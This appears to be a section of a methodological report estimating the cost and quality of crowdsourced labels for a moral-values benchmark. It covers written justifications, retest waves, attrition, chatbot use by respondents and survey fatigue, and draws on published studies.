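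Asking people to rate each fact or argument as they read, as the Dutch and Maryland surveys do, makes the text harder to skip, although someone in a hurry can still click through the ratings. Four ratings at five seconds each add 20 seconds to a briefing, which costs about as much as one comprehension question. The ratings also show researchers which facts people considered important.

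## What does asking for a written justification add?

People write much more slowly than they read, so in the running example a label with a paragraph of reasons costs more than twice as much as a label with its own 300-word briefing. A builder can instead ask respondents to write a single sentence, or to mark the words in the item that support their answer. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of seven datasets for testing models that explain their answers, also distinguishes marked passages from free text. Two of its datasets came with both, and it uses only the marked passages.

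### How long does marking words take?

The studies that timed this task are several years old and mainly used web pages and film reviews, not moral questions. Their estimates of the time marking adds range from two seconds to two minutes.

In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) asked crowd workers how relevant a web page was to a search. In one version of the task, workers also pasted two or three sentences from the page to support their rating. Workers who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds per task with the excerpt and 27 without it.

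These experienced workers made up only 8% of the workforce but did about half the work. They were slower on their first few tasks, and their times fell more gradually when they had to find an excerpt. Someone who answers a dozen items in one session doesn't get that much practice. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) is a longer account of the same experiment. It adds that paying the same for both versions may have affected the comparison. It also describes a 2007 study in which one of its researchers and two students took twice as long to judge film reviews when they had to highlight their evidence. Those annotators had to mark several passages per review, which may explain some of the difference.

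*ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) timed 178 Mechanical Turk workers on 200 short film reviews. On average, workers took 141 seconds to decide whether a review was positive or negative, 110 seconds to highlight the words that supported an answer already on the screen, and 263 seconds to do both. Highlighting therefore added 122 seconds, or 87%, to the time needed for the decision alone.

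McDonnell and colleagues suggest that practised workers find their evidence while deciding, so pointing to it takes hardly any extra effort. In the later experiment, doing both tasks together took 12 seconds longer than doing them separately, though it should have saved time if this were true of everyone. Most of the workers probably had little practice, since three workers did each task on each review and each worker gave only about ten answers.

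The percentage increases in these studies are a better guide than the added seconds. More than two minutes is a long time to decide whether a short review is favourable, and it may include reading instructions or taking breaks. If marking adds 87 to 100% to the running example's 35 seconds, an item takes 66 to 70 seconds and a usable label costs 42 to 45 cents. The label would cost 23 cents if marking added two seconds, and $1.04 if it added 122 seconds.

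Marking also works only when the item contains the support for an answer. McDonnell and colleagues let workers type a fixed phrase when the page's text could not support their rating, and workers did so about 10% of the time. Moral answers often depend on a principle that isn't stated in the scenario, such as the view that people should keep their promises. If a respondent marks the words that describe a promise, readers can tell that she noticed it but not why it mattered to her.

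### What do a sentence and a paragraph cost?

Munir and colleagues required a justification of at least 50 words for every item, and people wrote about 62 on average. In the group without a preparatory conversation, subtracting the median time spent on everything except labelling from the median session time leaves 35.9 minutes for ten items, or about 3.6 minutes each. This figure is approximate because it subtracts one median from another, but it is close to the group's mean time per item.

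At that pace, four items fit into the running example's 20-minute session, and each usable label costs $1.56. A 21-minute session fits five items and lowers the cost per usable label to $1.31.

Some of the 3.6 minutes went on reading the post, which was always under 30 words, and making three choices about it. If reading took 5 seconds and the choices took 20, about 190 seconds remain for the reasons, or 3 seconds per word. Most people can type faster than that, so they probably spent much of the time deciding what to say. Adding 190 seconds to the 35 for a plain label on a 100-word item gives 225 seconds, so a session still fits four items.

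The cost of a one-sentence justification is harder to estimate because none of these studies timed one. At 3 seconds per word, a 15-word sentence takes 45 seconds, which brings the time per item to 80 seconds and the cost to 52 cents. This may be too low, since people have to think of a reason before they write. If the sentence takes 90 seconds, the cost rises to 78 cents.

| Task | Time per item | Items per session | Price per usable label | Price of 50 labels |
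|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain label | 35 seconds | 29 | 21.5 cents | $10.75 |
| Marking words | 66 to 70 seconds | 14 or 15 | 42 to 45 cents | $21 to $22 |
| One sentence (estimate) | 80 seconds | 12 | 52 cents | $26 |
| Paragraph of at least 50 words | 225 seconds | 4 | $1.56 | $78 |

Marking words costs nearly the same as writing a sentence, so a benchmark builder can choose between them based on what they want to learn from the answers. A paragraph costs three times as much as a sentence, so the builder needs a stronger reason to ask for one.

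### How many written answers are lost?

The prices above assume that 85.5% of the labels are usable, as with plain labels, but written answers can fail in more ways. A compulsory text box prevents blanks but not nonsense. McDonnell and colleagues cite earlier research in which many workers required to write open comments submitted unhelpful text that was difficult to remove automatically. The team preferred excerpts partly because software can check whether an excerpt appears on the page and has the right length.

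A minimum length can also encourage padding. Munir and colleagues examined 120 reasons written by 12 people who had gone through the preparatory conversation. Two of the 12 ended all ten of their reasons with the same sentence, which would still count toward a minimum length.

A poor justification doesn't always mean the answer is bad. Someone may choose sincerely and then write "it's just wrong" several times to fill the box. The researcher can keep the choice, but has paid $1.56 for a label without a useful justification. If the researcher instead discards 10% of the labels because of their justifications, each remaining label costs $1.73. Discarding 20% raises the cost to $1.95.

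Prolific does not charge for respondents who give up, so they add little to the bill, but their departure changes the sample. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that workers may try a task, find it too slow for the pay and abandon it. If a written paragraph is compulsory, the people who leave are probably those who type slowly or find writing hard. A benchmark could then represent the values of people who write easily, even if the sample matched the population on age and sex when the survey began.

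### Did the respondent write the reasons?

A chatbot saves a respondent only a few seconds on a multiple-choice answer, but it can save about three minutes on a paragraph. The Swiss study estimated that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI models on a writing task, so its estimate is a better guide for written justifications than for multiple-choice surveys. The estimate is too old to give the current rate on other platforms, but it makes it risky to assume that the rate is low.

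If a researcher discards 30% of the texts as machine-written, along with their labels, each usable label costs $2.23. At 46%, it costs $2.89. If nobody identifies the machine-written texts, a label still appears to cost $1.56, but some of the money has paid for reasons a model wrote. Those reasons would be especially harmful in a study comparing people's reasons with models', such as the one by Russo and colleagues.

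Munir and colleagues asked participants to use their own words, disabled pasting in the text boxes and relied on Prolific's screening for suspiciously fast submissions. They did not measure how many machine-written reasons these steps prevented. Participants could still retype a chatbot's answer. At 40 words a minute, copying 62 words takes about 93 seconds, which is roughly half the time needed to write the paragraph unaided and may well be slow enough to pass a speed check. Disabling pasting also rules out the copied excerpts that McDonnell and colleagues used, although respondents could still highlight words on the screen. Highlighting gives them less reason to consult a chatbot, because marking a phrase takes about as long as pasting an item into another window.

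Reading a chatbot's reasons may also change the label. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had people read arguments written by GPT-4o, then rate the plausibility of answers to everyday questions on a five-point scale. They compared these ratings with those from an earlier study without arguments. Arguments against an answer lowered its average rating from 3.2 to 2.3 for questions about social situations, and from 3.4 to 2.6 for questions of general knowledge. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered those of correct ones.

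These questions were about common sense, not morality, and the researchers supplied the arguments, whereas a survey respondent would have to ask for one. But someone who asks for help with the wording before settling on an answer could be swayed in the same way. A survey can prevent this by locking the answer before the text box appears. Respondents then can't change their answers as they write, though, and a builder may be asking for reasons to make them reconsider.

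### What can a researcher do with the text?

Asking workers for an excerpt to support each rating of a web page improved the ratings, even when nobody used the excerpts. McDonnell and colleagues found that a single worker agreed with the official judgment 65% of the time without an excerpt and 80% with one. Kutlu and colleagues later found improvements among both experienced and inexperienced workers, though only 43% of the data had survived a loss of files. Having to find an excerpt may make people read more carefully, or it may drive careless people away. Either effect would help a value benchmark, but without an answer key its builder could not measure the improvement as accuracy.

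Workers who gave excerpts also agreed with one another more. Agreement rose from 0.61 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Closer agreement is welcome when workers are judging whether a page matches a search, but on a disputed moral item it could mean either that people read more carefully or that they favoured answers that were easy to defend.

Written justifications can also help find poor answers, but the method McDonnell and colleagues tried would suit a value benchmark badly. They removed ratings whose excerpts overlapped little with other workers' excerpts, which raised the accuracy of five workers' combined judgment from 92% to 96%. Kutlu and colleagues report that the same filter lowered accuracy in a later study. On a moral item, the filter would remove ratings from people who noticed something others had missed.

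The later study, *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), gathered about 25,000 ratings of 5,000 pairs of documents and search topics, and used the workers' reasons to investigate why assessors disagree. This use of reasons is closer to what a value benchmark needs. The study collected half as many ratings as the 50,000 labels in the running example, so asking for evidence is at least feasible on that scale.

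Free text can reveal more than excerpts, though perhaps less often than one would expect for the price. Munir and colleagues also examined 120 reasons from 12 people who had not gone through the conversation. In 41% of them, the writer appealed only to the literal wording of the post. Marking the words would have captured much of this for less than a third of the price. The other reasons drew on things that marked words can't express, such as principles, guesses about the context or the author's motives, and the writer's own experience. The sample is small, and the researchers chose the posts for their ambiguity, so the proportions could be quite different for moral dilemmas.

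Somebody also has to read the justifications. At 62 words each, 50,000 paragraphs contain 3.1 million words. One person reading 238 words a minute would need about 217 hours, which costs roughly $8,700 at $40 an hour, or 17 cents per paragraph. Sorting the reasons into categories takes longer. If two people each spend a minute categorizing every paragraph, as a check on each other, that costs $1.33 per paragraph, nearly as much as the label.

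Munir and colleagues had two people code only 240 of the 1,040 reasons. Coding 2,000 paragraphs in the same way, at a minute each, would cost about $2,670. A builder who plans to study only 2,000 paragraphs has little reason to buy 50,000.

### Could only some items ask for reasons?

A survey can ask each respondent for a paragraph on one or two randomly chosen items and collect bare answers to the rest. In the running example, the prices would be as follows:

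| Paragraphs per session | Items per session | Price per usable label | Paragraphs per item, out of 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 21.5 cents | 0 |
| One | 23 | 27 cents | About 2 |
| Two | 18 | 35 cents | About 6 |
| One for every item | 4 | $1.56 | 50 |

With one paragraph per session, the whole benchmark yields about 2,200 paragraphs, and a label costs only 6 cents more than a plain one. The saving comes from buying fewer paragraphs, since each still takes 190 seconds and costs about 99 cents after the allowance for unusable answers.

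A set of 2,200 paragraphs, two per item, can show what kinds of reasons people give across a benchmark or within a large topic, but not why they disagree about a particular item. A builder who wants to understand particular disputes would do better to choose 50 disputed items and collect a paragraph on each from all 50 respondents. That would produce 2,500 texts, a similar number to code.

Joshi and colleagues tried a similar saving when they trained models on film reviews and supplied highlighted words for only some of them. When the reviews with highlights were chosen at random, accuracy on a set of longer reviews was 90% with no highlights, 92% with highlights on 5% of the training reviews, 86% with 15%, 90% with 50% and 96% with all of them. These results are too erratic to suggest what share of reviews should have highlights, and they concern what a model learns, not how respondents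 behave.

The effect of a random request on the labels depends on when respondents learn of it. If the text box appears only after they have answered, it cannot prompt them to weigh their reasons while they decide. Their justification may include reasons that occurred to them only afterwards. The label is still a plain one, even though it comes with a justification. After the first surprise request, respondents may take more care with later answers or choose whatever is easiest to defend, in case another box appears.

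A builder could instead warn people at the start that some items will require reasons, without saying which. People might then think about every answer but write only one paragraph. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that workers take more care when someone can check their reasons, but the workers in that study had to supply an excerpt every time. An occasional request may have a weaker effect, so a builder should test 27-cent labels against $1.56 labels before treating them as equal.

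The survey software must select the items that require a written justification before respondents give any answers. If it asked for reasons only when someone called an action unacceptable, for example, respondents would soon learn that answering "acceptable" saves them three minutes.

If respondents learn just before an item that they must give reasons for their answer, they have a chance to think first, but only that item gets a justified label. Because the items that require reasons are chosen at random for each respondent, researchers can also compare answers given with and without reasons for the same items. With about two justified answers per item, this comparison would work only for the whole benchmark or for large groups of items.

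## What does a second answer after a delay cost?

In the running example, two usable answers from the same person to the same item, a week apart, cost about 52 cents, more than twice the 21.5 cents for a plain label. Some people take the first survey and never come back, and others come back but fail an attention check, so the researcher pays them without getting two answers to compare.

A matched pair is two usable answers by one person to one item. Its price is the total pay over both waves divided by the number of pairs left:

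price per matched pair = (pay in wave one + pay in wave two) / pairs left

### The price in a study of moral dilemmas

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report all the figures needed to calculate the cost of a second answer. They recruited 461 people through Prolific, asked them about six sacrificial dilemmas and paid them $1 per wave. In the first wave, 67 people failed the attention check. After 6 to 8 days, 356 people took the second wave, and 68 of them failed its check, which left 288.

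If everyone who took a wave received the $1, the two waves cost $461 and $356, or $817 before platform fees. The remaining 288 people supplied 1,728 matched pairs, at 47 cents each. In the first wave, 394 people passed the check and gave 2,364 usable answers, at 20 cents each. A matched pair therefore cost 2.4 times as much as a single answer. Not paying people who failed a check would have lowered both costs but barely changed the ratio.

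The ratio transfers to other surveys more easily than the dollar amounts, which depend on pay and session length. It holds if both sessions take the same amount of time. At this ratio, a pair in the running example costs 52 cents, 50 pairs cost $26, and the whole benchmark costs about $26,000. One paid hour yields about 31 pairs, compared with 74 plain labels.

The study probably lost more pairs to failed checks than to dropouts. If the researchers invited back only the 394 people who had passed the first check, 90% returned, 38 dropped out, and 68 failed the second check. If they invited all 461, only 77% returned. The price per pair is the same in both cases.

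*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), a thesis on the same sample, explains why the checks were strict. Careless answers would look like changes of mind, so one failure in any wave removed a person from every analysis. The check read like another dilemma but ended with an instruction to select a particular answer.

A less strict benchmark builder could keep the first answers of the 106 people who, on the 90% reading, passed the first check but gave no usable second answers. Those 636 answers could serve as plain labels. Crediting them at 20 cents each lowers the price of a pair from 47 to 40 cents, or from 52 to 44 cents in the running example. This makes sense only if the builder also needs plain labels and trusts the first answers of people who later failed a check.

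### How much does the return rate matter?

The table below uses the running example and keeps the failure rates of the dilemma study. The return rate is the share of people who passed the first check and then took the second wave.

| Return rate | People recruited for 50 pairs | Price per pair | Price of 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72 | 49 cents | $24.67 |
| 90% | 80 | 52 cents | $26.09 |
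| 75% | 96 | 58 cents | $29.10 |
| 50% | 145 | 76 cents | $37.96 |
| 25% | 289 | $1.29 | $64.56 |

Losing a few people adds little to the price per pair, since the researcher doesn't pay them for the second session. Bringing back the last 10% would save only 3 cents per pair. The price per pair climbs steeply once more than half the people leave.

The two kidney studies show how widely return rates can vary. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, all through Prolific, and asked them to make 60 choices a day, five days a week, for two weeks. Seventeen people gave all 600 answers in the first study, and 29 did in the second. The researchers analysed everyone who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

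Only 35% of participants completed the second study, but finishing meant coming back nine times. If the same share of people left after each session, about 89% returned each time. The same calculation gives 94% for the first study.

Median response times in these sessions were 5 to 7 seconds. The mean was about 8.5 seconds, so 60 choices took around eight and a half minutes. With three minutes of fixed time added, a session would cost about $3.07 per person at the running example's rates, and ten would cost about $31.

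Keswani and colleagues lost far more people. They recruited through the survey company Qualtrics and asked for up to five sessions, which averaged 22 minutes and came about 45 hours apart. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. Only 404 of them completed at least three sessions, 318 at least four, and 132 all five.

At $12 an hour, each session cost $4.40. The 404 people in the final sample took 1,662 sessions, so their pay came to about $18 each. Including pay for the other participants raises the cost to at least $29 per person in the final sample, or $38 if all 1,227 participants took a second session before most of them left.

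| Study | Source of respondents | Time between sessions | People who stayed | Average return per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, second wave | Prolific | 6 to 8 days | 356 of 394 | 90% |
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, third wave | Prolific | 6 to 8 days | 262 of 288 | 91% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, first study | Prolific | Mostly one day | 17 of 30 for ten sessions | 94% |
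| Boerstler and colleagues, second study | Prolific | Mostly one day | 29 of 82 for ten sessions | 89% |
| Keswani and colleagues | Qualtrics | About 45 hours | 132 of 1,227 for five sessions | 57% |

### What brings people back?

The length of the wait can't explain these differences, because most of the Qualtrics respondents dropped out over a wait of less than two days, while most people in the dilemma study returned after a week.

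The source of respondents and the length of the session are more likely causes. Both teams used Prolific's option to select people with a good record. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong required that researchers had accepted at least 95% of a person's earlier work. Boerstler and colleagues required 98% and 50 earlier submissions, so their respondents were used to completing studies. The Qualtrics sessions were also probably about twice as long as the Prolific sessions. None of these studies changed one condition while holding the others constant, so they can't show how much each one matters.

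A longer wait gives people more time to drop out, and it may not reveal more changes of mind. Rehren compares the dilemmas with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks how strongly people agree with general moral statements. In one study, 127 people answered the questionnaire again after two and a half years. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.68 to 0.73, depending on the type of statement, where 1 is perfect consistency. For the dilemmas, it was 0.67 after a single week. General statements may be easier to answer consistently than dilemmas, and people who stay in a study for years may be unusually consistent. Still, the comparison gives no reason to wait longer than a week or two.

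A bonus for completing every wave can also keep people in a study. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong paid $1 per wave, plus $1.25 to those who finished all three. After the last check, 241 people remained. Each set of three answers cost 97 cents, including 23 cents for the bonus, which was five times the price of a single answer. If people knew about the bonus from the start, it probably helped bring them back for the second wave too. Counting the whole bonus toward the matched pairs would raise their price from 47 to 66 cents.

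Whether a bonus saves money depends on how many people would return without one. If 90% would return anyway, a bonus can save almost nothing. In the running example, each session pays the respondent $4. If a bonus raises the return rate from 75% to 90%, the researcher can pay up to $1.06 per returning person, plus the platform's fee, before the bonus costs more than it saves. If it raises the rate from 50% to 90%, the limit is $4.18, which is more than the pay for a session.

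### Who is missing from the second wave?

Recruiting extra people replaces lost pairs, but it doesn't make the people who stay typical of those who started. The error from these departures equals the share of people lost multiplied by the difference between the answers of those who stayed and those who left. In the dilemma study, 37.5% of the original sample gave no usable pair. If approval of an action were 10 percentage points higher among those who stayed than among the others, the pairs would overstate approval by almost 4 points. The final sample of Keswani and colleagues excludes 71% of participants, so the same difference would produce an error of about 7 points.

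The dilemma study shows little sign of such a problem. Women made up 67% of recruits and 70% of those left after two waves. The average age rose from 32.8 to 33.1, and the share of students stayed at about a quarter. The measured stability also hardly depended on who stayed longer. The correlation between the first two waves was 0.66 among everyone who completed both and, in Rehren's thesis, 0.67 among those who also completed the third.

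Age and sex are weak evidence about values, though. People with little patience for moral puzzles may be more likely to leave, whatever their age. The researcher has already paid for everyone's first answers, so comparing those of people who left with those of people who stayed costs nothing more. If the two groups differ, the researcher can give more weight to people who stayed and whose first answers resemble those of the people who left. Comparing first answers can't show whether the people who left would have changed their minds more often.

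Background questions belong in the first wave for the same reason. Keswani and colleagues asked about age, race and gender at the start, but left education, religion and political views until the end of the fifth session. By then only 132 people remained, so nobody can compare the political views of those who stayed and those who left.

### Is the second answer more reflective?

Many people don't use a delay to think about their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the 241 people who completed all three waves whether they had thought about any of the dilemmas, or discussed them with others, outside the study. 46.5% said they had, and 16% reported changing their minds as a result. Participants who reported this accounted for only 17% of the changed ratings between the first two waves, and 19% of the reversals, in which a person switched sides on the question.

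If a pair counts as reflective only when the respondent gave the matter some thought, its price in the running example rises from 52 cents to $1.12. Even this is too low, because respondents counted as having thought if they had thought about just one of the six dilemmas, and the running example has 29 items.

The researchers looked for two other signs of reasoned change. They expected people who enjoy thinking, or who are open to evidence against their views, to revise their answers more often. Questionnaires about these traits predicted changes weakly or not at all, although one was unreliable. The researchers also expected reasoned changes to last. Instead, people who had already reversed an answer once had almost five times the odds of reversing it again between the second and third waves as people who had not. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the changes did not generally persist.

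For reversals, that conclusion is too strong. Only 12% of answers reversed between the second and third waves, so even with a fivefold increase in the odds, most people who had reversed once would not reverse again. A rough calculation from the two reversal rates suggests that about a third did. The other two thirds may have kept their new view, though some probably moved to the neutral midpoint. Small changes in rating look more like noise, since more than half of the people who had shifted once shifted again.

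The kidney choices are just as hard to interpret. Keswani and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to features such as a patient's number of child dependants, drinking or time on the waiting list. About half the participants, 196 of 404, belonged to two groups that tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or been tired. Another 153 gave unstable answers and changed the weight they put on different features. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting reasons as well as choices to tell such explanations apart.

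A survey could collect those reasons cheaply by showing respondents, at the end of the second session, the items on which their two answers differ and asking for one sentence about each. At a 14% rate of change, that is about four items out of 29. If each sentence takes 45 to 90 seconds, this adds 3 to 7 cents per matched pair. The question has to come after the last item so that respondents can't avoid writing by repeating their old answers.

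Throwing out every pair in which the answers differ would be a mistake. It would raise the price to 61 cents per remaining pair, if answers change at the same rate, and it would remove the people who are torn, making opinions in the benchmark look firmer than they are.

### What does a second answer add to the first?

Research on factual guesses gives some reason to ask the same person twice. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight general-knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. People then had to make a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later.

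The average of a person's two guesses was closer to the truth than either guess. When the second guess came immediately, the mean squared error (the average of the squared distances from the right answer) fell 8%, from 555 for the first guess to 508 for the average. When it came three weeks later, the error fell 18%, from 542 to 447. The second guesses were worse than the first, so people had probably not looked up the answers.

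Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Belgian psychology students and again found that averaging helped, whether the second guess came immediately or three weeks later. But Zwaan (2014) points out that the improvement over the first guess was not significantly larger after the delay, so the benefit of waiting is less certain.

Averaging guesses from two people improves accuracy more than averaging two guesses from one person. In *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, Gaertig and Simmons (2021) say that averaging one person's guesses has a similar but smaller benefit than averaging different people's. Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* reports a survey that asked the blog's readers to guess a distance twice. With absurd answers removed, the average error was 858 kilometres for the first guess and 845 for the mean of both. Averaging two guesses from different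 people gave a much smaller error.

Moral answers differ from these guesses because there is no true percentage for the average to approach. If someone approves of an action on Monday and condemns it a week later, the midpoint reflects indecision or a change of mind, not a more accurate verdict. Vul and Pashler also told people to make a different guess, whereas people retested on a moral question are free to repeat their first answer, and most do.

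A value benchmark can estimate the share of a group that gives each answer. To calculate how much a second answer helps, suppose people are evenly split on an item and a share d of them answer differently the second time. Suppose also that each person has a fixed tendency to say yes, and that each answer is an independent draw from that tendency. The correlation between a person's two answers is then 1 − 2d. Averaging the two answers multiplies the variance, a measure of random error, by (1 + correlation)/2, which equals 1 − d. So K people who answer twice estimate the group's share as precisely as K/(1 − d) people who answer once.

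With d at 14%, the average reversal rate in the dilemma study, 50 people answering twice are worth about 58 answering once. In the running example, eight more people would cost $1.75, while the second wave adds about $15. Even at 20%, the rate for the least stable dilemma, the second wave is worth only 12 or 13 extra people, who would cost about $2.70.

A retest adds almost nothing on clear-cut items. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on such items and 86 to 88% of the time on disputed ones. This is a reason to retest only the disputed items. But 50 matched pairs give an imprecise estimate of a single item's stability. If seven people out of 50 change their answer, the true rate of change could plausibly be from 7 to 26%.

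Builders who only want to know how often people contradict themselves can repeat items within one session, as Keswani and colleagues did, and as Boerstler and colleagues did in their second study. A pair then costs 43 cents, twice as much as a plain label, and nobody has to return. But participants may remember their first answer. The kidney researchers shuffled the order of the features and switched the patients from left to right, which disguises a short profile fairly well. A 100-word story is easier to recognise, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between waves even though a week had passed.

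Matched pairs are most useful for testing whether a model can predict particular people. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models fitted to the same person's two sessions agreed on about 80% of patient pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. Agreement between sessions was 89% for artificial respondents who followed one fixed rule throughout, so part of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to only 60 choices. The rest suggests that people's own inconsistency limits how well any model can predict them. A builder who collects only one answer per person cannot measure that limit.

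## How many items can one respondent answer well?

In the running example, each respondent answers 29 items in 20 minutes. A longer session spreads the three minutes of fixed time over more items and lets the researcher recruit fewer people. The table shows both effects for plain labels, assuming that the usable share stays at 0.855 however long people work.

| Items per session | Length of session | Price per usable label | Sessions for the whole benchmark |
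|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 minutes | 37 cents | 11,700 |
| 10 | 9 minutes | 28 cents | 5,850 |
| 20 | 15 minutes | 23 cents | 2,920 |
| 29 | 20 minutes | 21.5 cents | 2,020 |
| 60 | 38 minutes | 20 cents | 970 |
| 100 | 62 minutes | 19 cents | 580 |

Labels from very short sessions are expensive, but beyond 20 minutes the price per label hardly changes. Going from 29 items to 60 saves less than 2 cents per label, or about $830 over the whole benchmark, and that saving disappears if tiredness spoils 15% of the 31 extra answers. However, the longer session halves the number of respondents needed, which matters when suitable people are scarce, such as speakers of a small language.

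When all of a respondent's items share one briefing, a benchmark builder has a stronger reason to run longer sessions, because the cost of reading it is spread over more labels. With a 1,000-word briefing at the start, a label costs 30 cents in a 20-minute session and 23 cents in a 40-minute one.

### What do tired respondents do?

Tired respondents skip questions, answer faster than they can read, write less, or give the same answer to every item (straight-lining). In *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) put blocks of questions in random order, so the same questions came early for some people and late for others. When questions came late, respondents skipped more of them, wrote shorter text answers, and answered faster and more uniformly.

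These signs are harder to spot in a value benchmark. If the software requires an answer, a tired person clicks something instead of leaving a blank. If it also shuffles which option appears on the left, someone who always clicks left gives effectively random answers. Speed is an ambiguous sign because people also get faster with practice. In *The Impact of Splitting a Long Online Questionnaire on Data Quality*, Andreadis and Kartsounidou (2020) therefore flagged only people who answered a question in less time than it takes to scan the text and respond. At three times the average reading speed, a 100-word item would take about 8 seconds to read.

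Random clicks pull the result for a two-option item towards 50%. Suppose 80% of people find each action acceptable, and one answer in five during the last third of a session is a random click. If everyone sees the items in the same order, an item near the start will score 80% and one near the end 74%, so the later item will look more disputed only because of its position. Shuffling the order for each respondent removes this difference between items, but every item then scores about 78%, which is still below the true figure.

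### How soon do answers get worse?

Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (*Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, 2022) found clear signs of fatigue in very long surveys. They interviewed people in rural Liberia and Malawi for about two and a half hours and randomised the order of three groups of questions. They report that an extra hour raised the chance of a skipped question by 10 to 64%, a range that combines two kinds of question. When people had to list things from memory, such as money they had given to others, they usually listed 26 to 64% fewer after the extra hour. When the interviewer read through a fixed list, such as 35 foods, the chance of reporting an item fell by 10 to 19% in four of nine categories and did not clearly change in the other five.

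Saying no saved these respondents time, because a yes often led to further questions. Respondents can't save time this way on a moral scenario that takes a single answer. The first of the shuffled questions also came more than an hour into the interview, so the experiment can't show whether respondents were already tired after 20 minutes.

In *Survey ordering and the measurement of welfare*, Rahman, Bloem and Bellemare (2025) asked 3,931 people in Bangladesh about 41 kinds of household asset, either 5 or 70 minutes into a survey that took 75 minutes on average. In the full sample, the delay made no detectable difference to the number or value of the assets people reported. It did seem to matter for people with fewer than six years of schooling and for those in larger households, but these comparisons were exploratory, and searching several subgroups can turn up differences by chance. Still,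 a benchmark builder who looks only at averages could miss fatigue among less educated respondents.

Answers to a web survey changed much sooner. In *Reduction of Measurement Error due to Survey Length*, Peytchev and Peytcheva (2017) analysed the answers of 732 people who rated their own diet and exercise on a seven-point scale, from much less than they should to much more. One group reached these questions after an average of 2.7 minutes, and another after 10.2. The later group rated their vegetable eating 3.92 on average, compared with 4.63 in the earlier group, and their fruit eating 3.46, compared with 4.20. The two groups' answers about sweets hardly differed.

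Peytchev and Peytcheva treat the early answers as the accurate ones and attribute the difference to survey length. But the later group had also answered a different set of questions beforehand, which may have changed how they judged their own habits, and seven and a half minutes is a short time to become that tired. A better sign of careless answering is that answers to the six questions explained 17% of the variation in people's body mass index (a measure of weight for height) when the questions came late, compared with 25% when they came early.

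In *Surely Shorter is Better?*, Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025) tested much longer questionnaires by sending Austrian households one of two versions of the European Social Survey, announced as taking 35 or 50 minutes. Both took about ten minutes longer than announced, on average. The final part of each version contained 21 short descriptions of people with different values, and respondents said how much each person was like them. Answers to these items varied as much after the long questionnaire as after the short one, so there was no sign of extra straight-lining (giving the same answer to every item). Of the 121 questions common to both versions, people skipped an average of 3.4 in the long one and 3.2 in the short one.

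The 21 descriptions resemble value benchmark items more than questions about food or livestock do. However, both groups had already worked for a long time when they reached the descriptions. If quality fell during the first half hour and then levelled off, the comparison would not show it. The researchers also paid well, with €5 in advance and a voucher for €10 or €25 afterwards.

People seem to tire little when they repeat the same kind of choice. In 2015, political scientists asked 4,921 Mechanical Turk workers to choose between two imaginary presidential candidates 30 times in a row. Each candidate's profile listed 4 to 20 details, always including party and education. Party affected the chance of being chosen by 26 percentage points in the first choice, 24 in the second and 23 in the thirtieth. The effect of education fell from 19 points to 15 after the first choice and was 14 in the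 last. A sample of 1,613 people from a survey company gave similar results. But these were paid and often experienced survey takers, and candidates are easier to compare than unfamiliar policies.

### Should the limit be in items or minutes?

Studies of moral and social judgments have asked for very different numbers of items in one sitting:

| Study | Task | Items | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
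| Boerstler and colleagues | Choose between two kidney patients | 60 | 8.5 minutes |
| Davani and colleagues | Rate a short comment | 40 | 13 minutes |
| Nie and colleagues | Judge a story | 5 or 6 | 13 minutes |
| Munir and colleagues | Judge a post and write at least 50 words | 10 | 36 minutes |

Forty comments took about as long as half a dozen stories. A limit of 30 items could therefore mean a little over four minutes of kidney choices or almost two hours of written reasons. DICES, a collection of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, is an extreme case. In one part of it, each rater judged 350 conversations. At a minute each, that would take nearly six hours, which is too long for one session.

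A limit in minutes is more useful than a limit in items, because tiredness and the share of fixed time in a session both depend on how long people work. Three minutes of fixed time take up 15% of a 20-minute session and 7.5% of a 40-minute one, whatever the items are. The type of work also matters, since composing reasons for ten minutes is probably more tiring than choosing between short profiles for ten minutes.

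Hanson and colleagues collect some evidence on how long people will spend on a survey. When Galesic and Bosnjak announced a length of 10 minutes, 75% of people started the survey, compared with 65% for 20 minutes and 62% for 30. Members of two German online panels told Revilla and Hoehne (2020) that the ideal length was 10 to 15 minutes and the maximum 20 to 28. These figures measure willingness, not answer quality, but they put the running example's 20 minutes near the upper end of what people find comfortable.

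The percentages from household surveys shouldn't be applied to moral scenarios, because listing last month's gifts or purchases depends on memory, whereas a scenario supplies its own facts. Choosing between candidates is more like judging a scenario, but it uses the same table every time, so people learn where to look. Each scenario is a new story, and 29 of them come to 2,900 words. Reading them may be more tiring than reading 30 tables, or the variety may keep people interested. The experiments with candidates, values and assets suggest that a 20-minute session of plain labels is reasonable. They give less support for 40 minutes of written justifications, which none of them tested.

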